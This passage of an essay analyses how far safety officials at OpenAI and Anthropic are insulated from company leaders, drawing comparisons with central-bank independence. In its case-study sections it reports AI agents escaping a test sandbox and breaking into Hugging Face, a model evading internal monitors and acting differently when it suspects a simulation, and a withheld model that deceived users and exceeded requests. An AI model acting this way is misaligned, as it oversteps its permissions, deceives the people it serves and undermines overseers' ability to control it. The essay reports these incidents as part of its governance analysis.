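OpenAI applied extra safeguards to Astra, and it had slowed some training while it worked on them. But it chose those safeguards when the model already existed and the company wanted to release it, which a rule written in advance is supposed to prevent. Even if every safeguard was adequate, the framework didn't bind anyone when it was most needed.

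### Anthropic's joint decision

Anthropic's frontier safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and is still the latest, according to a web page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it.

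The RSO is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions about models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the safety work has enough resources, and settles questions of interpretation. If the chief executive and the RSO must both agree, each of them has a veto, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. It also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, how long the RSO serves, or who may dismiss them. A chief executive who could choose a new RSO could soon get around the old one's veto.

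Version 3.4 doesn't name the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. If he still holds it, he is probably much harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee, and colleagues would notice if he objected to a release. But a co-founder has a large personal stake in the company's success. Turkey's government would have had trouble removing a central bank governor who had helped found the ruling party, but nobody would have called that governor independent of the party.

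After the two decide, they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees. The procedure does not require them to wait for a response before they release a model. The board and the trustees may therefore learn of an objection too late to act on it, which is a serious weakness if outsiders can already use the model.

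The board and the LTBT must approve the report only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same risk. The requirement is sensible because leaders under competitive pressure are especially likely to use this argument. However, someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the RSO. The people who would have to share the decision can therefore influence whether the board and the LTBT must approve it. For example, they could write a report that emphasises a model's benefits and mentions rivals only briefly.

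The policy's promises also depend on rivals. Anthropic publishes recommendations for what all developers should do at each level of danger, but since February 2026 it has not promised to follow all of them alone. It commits to delaying a sufficiently capable model in two situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
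- If every relevant competitor has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies in the situation many people worry about most, a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause. There is a reasonable argument for not committing to pause in this case, because a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But it leaves the RSO without a firm rule to cite when commercial pressure is greatest. A central bank would be in a similar position if the law required it to keep inflation low only while neighbouring countries did the same.

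The chief executive can also stop releases without relying on the policy. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called the company's latest measures voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". A voluntary pause shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to hold back at that moment, but not that anyone could make them keep the pause in place if they changed their minds.

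### The trust that elects Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is the closest thing Anthropic has to an independent body. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic says they have no financial interest in its success. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

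A one-year term is very short by central bank standards. But a short term is most dangerous when the official's superior decides whether to renew it, as in Turkey after 2018. Here the other trustees decide, so the chief executive can't get rid of an awkward trustee by waiting for their term to end. This gives less protection to a trustee who disagrees with the other four.

The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of the board's seven directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can also stop company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held the other three. The remaining directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei,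 the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive breaks ties, so the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others while the fourth seat was vacant.

Electing directors is a slow way to influence a release. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. The model could already be on sale by then. The trust can therefore more easily influence who runs the company and how cautious they are than stop a particular model, except when the marginal-risk rule requires the trust's approval.

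Anthropic strengthened the trust in April 2026. The company must now brief the trustees regularly, commission an outside review of a Risk Report if they ask for one, and get their approval of the reviewers. The outside review gives the trustees information that doesn't depend entirely on the company's staff. The reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly, but the company doesn't have to hold a release until they finish.

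It's harder to tell how secure the trust itself is. Its designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders and said the required majority would grow over time. A critic's post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, drew attention to the same provision.

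loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that would let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic has not published that agreement. This is a significant gap, because outsiders can't say how many stockholders it would take to weaken the trust, or whether the number is realistic.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public makes the question more pressing. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the trust keeps its right to choose a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders would receive a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported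 that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. If the founders' votes count towards the majority needed to amend it, the founders would already have a large part of that majority.

The founders' share insulates Anthropic's leaders from investors. That could help safety, because leaders who want to delay a model won't have to fear a stockholder revolt. But it doesn't protect the RSO from those leaders. If the founders want to release a model, the RSO would need protection from them, and the share makes them more powerful. Only the trust's directors could then stop the release.

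### Published rules that a company can rewrite

Like central banks, these two companies have mostly published their safety officials' mandates. Anthropic's policy sets out the RSO's duties, the procedure for decisions and the conditions for delay, and it includes a log of every change since 2023. The California memorandum, which is public, states what the SSC may do. The important unpublished texts are the SSC's contract, the 2024 board resolution that defines its authority, and the LTBT's trust agreement.

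The more serious problem is who can change these rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. The LTBT's trustees cannot veto changes, though they elect most of the board. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, it issued five versions, from 3.0 to 3.4.

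Many of these revisions had little to do with temptation. The April version gave the trust more power, and others clarified what would count as a dangerous capability. Some relaxed a requirement. Version 3.4, for example, allowed the company to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Anthropic's reason, that some of the information was too sensitive to circulate widely, is plausible. A policy for a fast-changing technology needs frequent revision, but this also makes it easier to change a rule shortly before it becomes inconvenient. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans another framework, on the speed of AI development, by mid-January 2027.

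Central bank mandates aren't permanent either, but even the Fed chose its inflation target within a mandate from Congress. At an AI developer, the leaders who want to release a model also help write the standard for releasing it. OpenAI's commitments to California are the main exception among these documents, because the company can't cancel them on its own.

In May 2026 OpenAI also published a second, weaker set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain points out that it omits several promises in the Preparedness Framework, including the promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities and the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging risk. OpenAI can be penalized under California law for breaching the new framework, but the Preparedness Framework remains voluntary, so the company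 has less to lose if it ignores the advisory group.

Other large developers have relied more on internal bodies. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework assigned corporate councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve responses to dangerous capabilities. Meta's framework of the same month left release decisions to a leadership team. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also controls a majority of its stockholders' votes, so an official who blocked a release Zuckerberg wanted would have no independent majority of stockholders to appeal to.

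### Tenure compared with a central banker's

The table compares the people who have the most formal power over releases at OpenAI and Anthropic to a Fed governor. "Not stated" means that the California memorandum or the RSP does not include this information.

| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's RSO | Anthropic's LTBT trustees | Fed governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Presumably the nonprofit's board | Not stated | The existing trustees | The president, with the Senate's consent |
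| Term | Not stated | Not stated | One year | 14 years |
| Grounds for removal | Not stated | Not stated | Unpublished | "For cause" only |
| Main power | Halting a release | Deciding jointly with the chief executive | Electing most of the board | Voting on interest rates |
| Who can change that power | The nonprofit's board, after notifying California | Anthropic's board, after consulting the LTBT | Trustees and stockholders, or enough stockholders alone | Congress |
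| Resources | What the nonprofit's board decides it reasonably needs | No fixed budget | Briefings, and outside reviews on request | The Fed's own income |

The SSC and the LTBT are partly insulated. Their members don't report to the chief executive, who can't act alone to remove them. Kolter has a university career outside OpenAI, and the LTBT's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit ("all of humanity"), also has a legal role in preserving the SSC's powers.

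Employees have much less protection, even though the outside members depend on their work. A company can usually dismiss an American employee without giving a reason, and it can reassign a team or cut its budget without changing any published policy. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can more easily confirm that a president has dismissed a central bank governor than that a company has disbanded a team.

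Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and sends the board a quarterly summary. At least one of the people who can receive complaints about the RSO must be a director. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

These promises cover someone who reports that the company has broken its rules. But if an RSO refuses to approve a release, the chief executive can replace the officer without necessarily breaking any rule in the policy. Lisa Cook kept voting at the Fed while the courts considered her case, but an RSO removed just before a release would have no published right to stay in the job during a dispute, and a successor could approve the model the same day.

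## When safety staff and company leaders disagreed, whose decision stood?

OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back five days later. This is the best-known dispute between an AI developer's chief executive and the people with formal power over him. OpenAI has since delayed several models on safety grounds, and the delays have held, but there is no public evidence that its leaders opposed any of them. Outsiders therefore don't know what would happen if a safety official refused a release that the leaders badly wanted.

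The best evidence about 2023 is the testimony that several former insiders gave under oath in spring 2026. They testified in the trial of Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, which argued that it had improperly become a for-profit company. For 2025 and 2026, outsiders depend mostly on journalists and on what the companies chose to publish.

### Two objections that failed

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the authority to do so because the nonprofit controlled the company, and they had no duty to investors. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put at risk. Altman returned, and Helen Toner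 and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted against him, lost their seats (Fortune, 2026).

The testimony suggests the directors acted more on general distrust than on a dispute about one model. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

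According to OpenAI, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But a breakdown in trust can still affect safety, because a board that oversees releases depends on the chief executive for much of what it knows, and it can't oversee them if it doesn't believe him.

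The old board had more power over Altman than the SSC has today because it could dismiss him, but the dismissal didn't last. Microsoft and the employees had no vote, but they sided with Altman and could have left the company without staff. In 2018, currency traders had briefly protected Turkey's central bank by making interference expensive. At OpenAI, the people with similar leverage used it against the board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive.

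The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google employees who reviewed the company's AI products had recommended against releasing its chatbot, Bard. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the manager of the review group, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their assessment and played down the risks. Google released Bard in March and called it an experiment. Gennai said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks, and that reviewers weren't supposed to recommend for or against a launch. If she was right about their role, the reviewers could only describe risks, so they had no decision that could be overruled.

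### Releases that bypassed the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft used to run a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Two stories about models that did not go through its review are easy to confuse.

The better-documented case involves Microsoft. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India with an early form of GPT-4 before the board had approved it. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after investigating. The confirmation is strong evidence because a company has little reason to make up such an admission. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the launch in India was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to fire Altman.

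In the other episode, Murati testified that Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, to skip the board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. McCauley gave a similar account, but a press summary of her testimony places the launch in India, probably because it confuses the two episodes.

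Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati's statement supports only part of that claim, because a model can still be reviewed after someone wrongly says it needn't be, and accounts of the trial disagree on whether GPT-4 Turbo was. She was under oath, but she had also left OpenAI and founded a rival.

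If Murati is right, Altman said the safety board had no say over this model instead of trying to overrule it. Bypassing a board this way is hard to guard against because the board never issues a refusal that someone has to reverse. An Australian-style procedure, with written objections and a published order, would never have begun. It would help if someone other than the person who wants the release decided which models need review, and if the safety board were told about every model, including those supposedly exempt.

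### The tests that nobody stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face. The first signs had appeared in May, when an internal team noticed that AI agents (models working on a task by themselves) were using an improvised message board and that some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the agents. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

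A week later the agents crashed an internal server. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents found another way out and attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise its own models were responsible. Its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

OpenAI wrote afterwards that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry, called the failure to act more drastically "reckless" and complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report. The main facts are probably reliable, since they come from the company and embarrass it. The redactions make it harder to judge how obvious the danger looked to the people on call.

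As far as anyone outside knows, no leader overruled a safety official here, because the question never reached a safety official. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation, but not whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. A few employees at an AI developer can make the most important safety decision of the year during a routine shift, whereas nobody at a central bank can change the interest rate without the rate-setting committee's knowledge. Protecting the tenure of the safety committee's chair would not affect a decision made that way.

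OpenAI's remedy was to make pausing the default, whereas in June staff had needed a reason to stop a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that now sends the most serious alerts to the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This probably does more for safety than a stronger committee would have, although the published rule doesn't protect an employee who pauses an expensive training run and turns out to be wrong.

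### Promises that the companies dropped or rewrote

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever announcing his departure. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members elsewhere. Unnamed employees told reporters that the team had never received close to its promised share.

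Leike was well placed to know, and he made the complaint under his own name. But even a sympathetic judge would have had trouble finding a breach. The promise covered four years and set no amount for any one year, so after ten months OpenAI could have said that most of the computing power was still to come. The Fed collects its own income, whereas a safety team that has to request each allocation from the people it is meant to restrain depends on their willingness to grant it.

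Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. In February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did. It argues in the new version that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

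The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the promise and already had rivals. By 2026 its models were much closer to the level at which a pause might be necessary, so the promise had become harder to keep. Kydland and Prescott described this pattern, and it can occur even if everyone at Anthropic was sincere at both dates. The company may also have learned from events. In 2023 its leaders might have hoped that competitors would adopt similar commitments or that governments would require them, and by 2026 they could see how much of that had happened.

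No one in Anthropic's safety function is known to have objected. If the company followed its own procedure, the Responsible Scaling Officer joined the chief executive in proposing the change. An officer who helps rewrite a rule can't easily defend the old one, and a central bank governor who helped the finance minister draft a looser inflation target would have the same difficulty.

Still, changing the rule in public is much better than quietly breaking it. It resembles New Zealand's override clause, which required the government to publish any new aim. Anthropic's change also applied to every model, and outsiders could read the reasons and dispute them. But New Zealand's orders expired within a year unless the government renewed them, while Anthropic's new policy sets no date for restoring the old promise.

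Anthropic still took precautions afterwards. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills, and its head of product management described the release as "deliberately more conservative". In August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its work, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Eadicicco reported that Amodei announced the voluntary pause in general releases on 30 November. Each of these decisions may have been right, but since February such decisions have depended much more on what Anthropic's leaders thought at the time.

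### Safety staff who left

Several senior people left OpenAI's safety and ethics work in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on the company's mission; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Axios doesn't connect any of them to a particular decision, so their departures don't show that they lost an argument. Heidecke announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, so he can't have been reacting to that. People in these jobs also get very good offers from other companies, and OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February.

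Former employees' accounts can make a company look worse than it is, because people who lost arguments are more likely to leave and to talk about it. Those who stay may have won their arguments or stopped raising objections. Silence from former employees isn't reassuring either, since they may have had a financial reason not to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI abandoned those terms after journalists reported them.

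Departures can also restrain the leaders. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused some work in August. If so, OpenAI's staff could now make it hard for leaders to ignore safety concerns, as they had made it hard to remove Altman in 2023. This protects safety staff as long as most of their colleagues agree with them. A lone official who refused a release that most staff wanted would have no such protection, and might face a revolt.

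### Delays that held

The most direct evidence that the SSC uses its powers is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain.

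Kolter was under oath and would know. His account rules out the most pessimistic view of the SSC, that it approves whatever the company sends it. But OpenAI hasn't said which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether the company would otherwise have been ready to release those models. These details matter because asking for three months on the eve of a launch is very different from asking for a week that the engineers also want. The lack of pushback could mean that leaders accepted the committee's authority, that they agreed with its requests, or that the committee requested only what it expected them to accept, as the threatened official does in Lohmann's model.

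Altman announced one delay himself. In July 2025, a week before OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, he wrote that the company needed more time to test "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, explaining that the company couldn't withdraw the model once it was out. OpenAI released it in early August. Altman didn't say whether the SSC or anyone else had asked for the delay.

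#### The slowdown in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework required this, according to Axios, so the company was keeping a promise even though doing so was expensive. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also added monitoring, which it estimated used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

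Altman publicly defended the slowdown, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. No account of the slowdown mentions a leader who wanted to go faster. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, reports that Astra respected security boundaries better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A cautious official might well have hesitated to release a more capable model that was harder to monitor, while another might have preferred it to the less well-behaved model already in use. The overview doesn't report who approved the release or whether anyone argued against it.

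Later in September, a few weeks after Astra went on sale, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, although it often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation. This result was more worrying than that of OpenAI's own tests, which had appeared to settle the question, but it doesn't prove that the release was a mistake.

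#### The model that OpenAI withheld in September

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Some outlets called this a cancellation and others a delay, and both are fair because OpenAI dropped this version but meant to build later ones on the same underlying model.

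It isn't clear who made the decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that researchers had raised the concerns, and Jain explained the outcome. Press coverage otherwise attributes the decision to the company, without naming a person or a committee. OpenAI's safety staff can only make recommendations, so the company's leaders most likely made the decision or at least accepted it. The SSC could have forced it on them, but nothing public suggests it needed to.

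The delay hurt OpenAI. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Investors had also been reacting badly to news of powerful models, so Jackson doubts the cynical explanation that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models are.

But in September a release would have been risky too. Hawley was investigating the company, Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Australia's prime minister had just revealed that OpenAI's models had broken into government systems in June. OpenAI would have found it very hard to explain another incident caused by a model its own staff had found deceptive. Turkey's central bank raised rates sharply in September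 2018, once a crisis had made inaction more dangerous than angering the president, and outside pressure may have helped OpenAI's safety staff in a similar way.

### What the episodes have in common

Few of these episodes show whether a safety official can make a decision stand when company leaders disagree, because outsiders would need to know that the official wanted to stop and the leaders wanted to continue.

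| Episode | Known disagreement with leaders? | What stood | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Yes | The release | Unnamed sources, partly disputed |
| GPT-4 Turbo's review, 2023 | Alleged | Unclear | Murati's testimony |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Yes | Altman's return | Public events and testimony |
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | Yes | The leaders' allocation | Leike's statement, unnamed staff |
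| The SSC's two requests, reported in 2026 | No | The delays | Kolter's testimony |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0, 2026 | None known | The new policy | Anthropic's policy |
| OpenAI's hacking tests, 2026 | None known | The decision to continue | OpenAI's technical report |
| Astra slowdown, 2026 | None known | A delay of 27 days | OpenAI's statements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | None known | The decision to withhold it | OpenAI's statements |

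In all three episodes with a clear disagreement, the leaders' position stood. Where the cautious position stood, there is no sign that the leaders opposed it. This is consistent with safety staff prevailing only when the leaders agree with them, but the evidence is thin. All three disagreements date from 2023 and 2024, before OpenAI gave the SSC its present powers. They also became public largely because someone who lost was angry, whereas a safety officer who talks a reluctant chief executive out of a release has good reason to keep quiet and let the chief executive take the credit.

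Quiet overrides are also likely to be missing from the table. If a company's leaders had quietly overruled their safety staff ten times, and each override had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be about a 35% chance that outsiders never heard of any. The true odds are unknown, but companies can keep larger matters private for a while. OpenAI became aware of problems behind the Australian breaches in mid-August and first notified an affected organisation on 10 September, according to Young's *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (2026). It released Astra between those dates. Since news of a break-in at a government agency took that long to get out, an argument in a meeting might never become public.

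For the same reason, the shortage of cases from Meta and xAI shouldn't count in their favour. Meta disclosed that its models, too, had broken into outside systems during testing, but the disclosure doesn't show whether anyone there had wanted to stop. The trial produced only an opinion about xAI, from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee. She agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but called her view speculative. Jackson thinks that companies behind in the race, including Google, Meta and xAI's owner, have the strongest incentive to ignore safety concerns, which would make overrides most likely at the companies the public knows least about.

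### Do leaders who agree need to be restrained?

A defender of the companies could reply that this argument treats good news as a problem. In 2026 OpenAI's leaders slowed their most important model and withheld its successor. Anthropic's leaders announced a pause that no rule required. Toner, who had voted to fire Altman, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. If leaders want roughly what their safety staff want, insulation adds little except the risk of a protected official making a bad decision nobody can correct. The adapted version of Rogoff's model supports this up to a point, since a company whose aims are sound and stay the same gains nothing by appointing someone more cautious than itself.

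This explains the past year well, probably better than secret conflict does, but it is much less convincing as a forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which will bring in owners who may care less about safety. The investigations that made caution attractive in September will end. Turkey's central bank kept policy very strict in 2024 while its president tolerated high rates, but its governors had no more protection than the ones he had dismissed. Freedman told Axios that how long efforts like the August pause last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is safe.

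Leaders and safety staff at the same company may also share a view of the risks that the public would reject. In that case, a complete absence of conflict between them would be a bad sign. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 but told reporters that regulators should also check such judgements. Outside checks would catch a mistake shared by everyone inside the company, which an insulated officer from the same company might miss.

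Leaders who expect to keep accepting their safety staff's decisions would lose little by promising not to dismiss the person who makes them. They might still have a respectable reason to refuse, such as fear of being stuck with an official who has poor judgement. But a fixed term of two or three years, with removal only for incapacity or misconduct, would limit that risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly offered its safety officials even this limited protection.

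## Can a safety official be given anything like an inflation target?

Nobody has yet found a number that does for a safety official what an inflation target does for a central banker. The candidates so far measure how capable a model is, how much has already gone wrong, or someone's opinion of the danger, and the developer usually does the measuring. Some could still be useful as warnings or as one of several conditions for a release.

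### What a central bank gets from its target

Britain's 2% inflation target works partly because the national statistics office, rather than the Bank of England, measures inflation and publishes the figure every month. If the figure is more than a percentage point from the target, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter. People who can't judge whether a particular interest rate was wise can still see when the Bank has missed its target.

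A target also makes interference easier to detect. When Turkey's central bank held its rate in July 2018, outsiders could compare inflation of about 15% with a target of 5% and ask why the bank had stopped raising rates. If the bank had only been told to act prudently, the same decision would have been much harder to criticise.

The target also gives officials a personal reason to resist pressure. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?* (2016) that delegation makes a promise credible only if central bankers' reputations depend on keeping prices stable.

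### Contracts and targets in Rogoff's model

In theory, a target can even replace Rogoff's conservative official, who lowers inflation but leaves output more exposed to shocks. The economist Carl Walsh showed in 1995 that a government could avoid this cost by appointing someone with the same priorities as society and penalising them for inflation. In the notation used earlier, the official then minimises:

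π² + λ(y − k)² + tπ

Here t is the penalty for each point of inflation. People work out that the official will deliver average inflation of λk − t/2, so a penalty of t = 2λk brings expected inflation down to zero. The official then chooses:

π = −λε/(1 + λ)

This is how society would want the official to respond to the shock ε. With λ = 1, k = 1 and a shock variance of 1, the right penalty is 2 and society's expected loss is 1.5. A government that could bind itself perfectly would produce the same loss, compared with 1.73 under the best conservative official. The penalty works because it rises by the same amount for each extra point of inflation, whatever the shock, so it cancels the constant temptation to inflate without changing the response to shocks.

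Muscatelli (1998), in *Inflation Contracts and Inflation Targets Under Uncertainty*, points out that a penalty is difficult to use in practice because it has to be in the same units as society's loss. Svensson avoids this by giving the official a target, π*, instead of a penalty. The official minimises (π − π*)² + λ(y − k)², and people expect inflation of π* + λk. The government should therefore set the target below the rate it wants by the size of the inflation bias, λk. If it wants 2% and the bias is one percentage point, it announces 1%, and the official overshoots the target by a point in an average year. Svensson accepted that people might not fully believe such a target, but thought it looked much easier to put into practice than a penalty.

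Other economists replied that the choice of official still matters. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, suppose that wage-setters learn something about a coming shock before they sign contracts. The inflation bias then varies with the shock, and a penalty or target fixed in advance can't adjust to it. In their model, a conservative official still helps even if the government also uses a contract, an inflation target and an employment target. Svensson found a similar problem when unemployment persists from one year to the next, because a constant target removes only the average bias.

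In Muscatelli's analysis, a government that doesn't know exactly what its official wants should lean towards a conservative, who offsets some of the extra variation that this uncertainty causes. If people disagree widely enough about how harmful inflation is, and the government in effect picks an official at random, it may do better not to delegate.

That last result is awkward for AI developers, because people disagree far more about the risk of catastrophe than about inflation. Choosing a safety official without knowing their views would be close to a lottery. A long public record like Paul Christiano's reduces the uncertainty, and Muscatelli mentions that a board would also help.

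These schemes all need a measurable outcome. A company can't dock an officer's pay for each point of catastrophic risk, or set a target slightly below the risk it will really accept, if nobody can measure the risk. Without a target, delegation depends on choosing a good person and making them hard to remove. A mediocre safety officer might not be found out for years, whereas a central bank governor who is no better will eventually miss the target in public. Tenure therefore matters more for a safety officer than for a governor. It is also more dangerous, because outsiders will struggle to tell whether a protected officer is right or just stubborn.

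### What should an unelected official decide?

Tucker, who later developed his argument in the book *Unelected Power*, sets four conditions for giving a policy to an independent agency:

- Society has settled what it wants.
- Someone can state the objective reasonably clearly.
- Delegation would substantially reduce a commitment problem.
- The agency wouldn't have to make major choices about who gains and who loses.

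He credits some of this to the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, who argued in 2007 that appointed officials are better suited than politicians to technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is a task of that kind.

Release decisions easily meet the condition about commitment but meet the others less well. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people haven't agreed how much medical progress or economic growth they would give up to make one slightly less likely. A release also gives much of the benefit to the developer's customers and shareholders, while people who never use the model share the risk.

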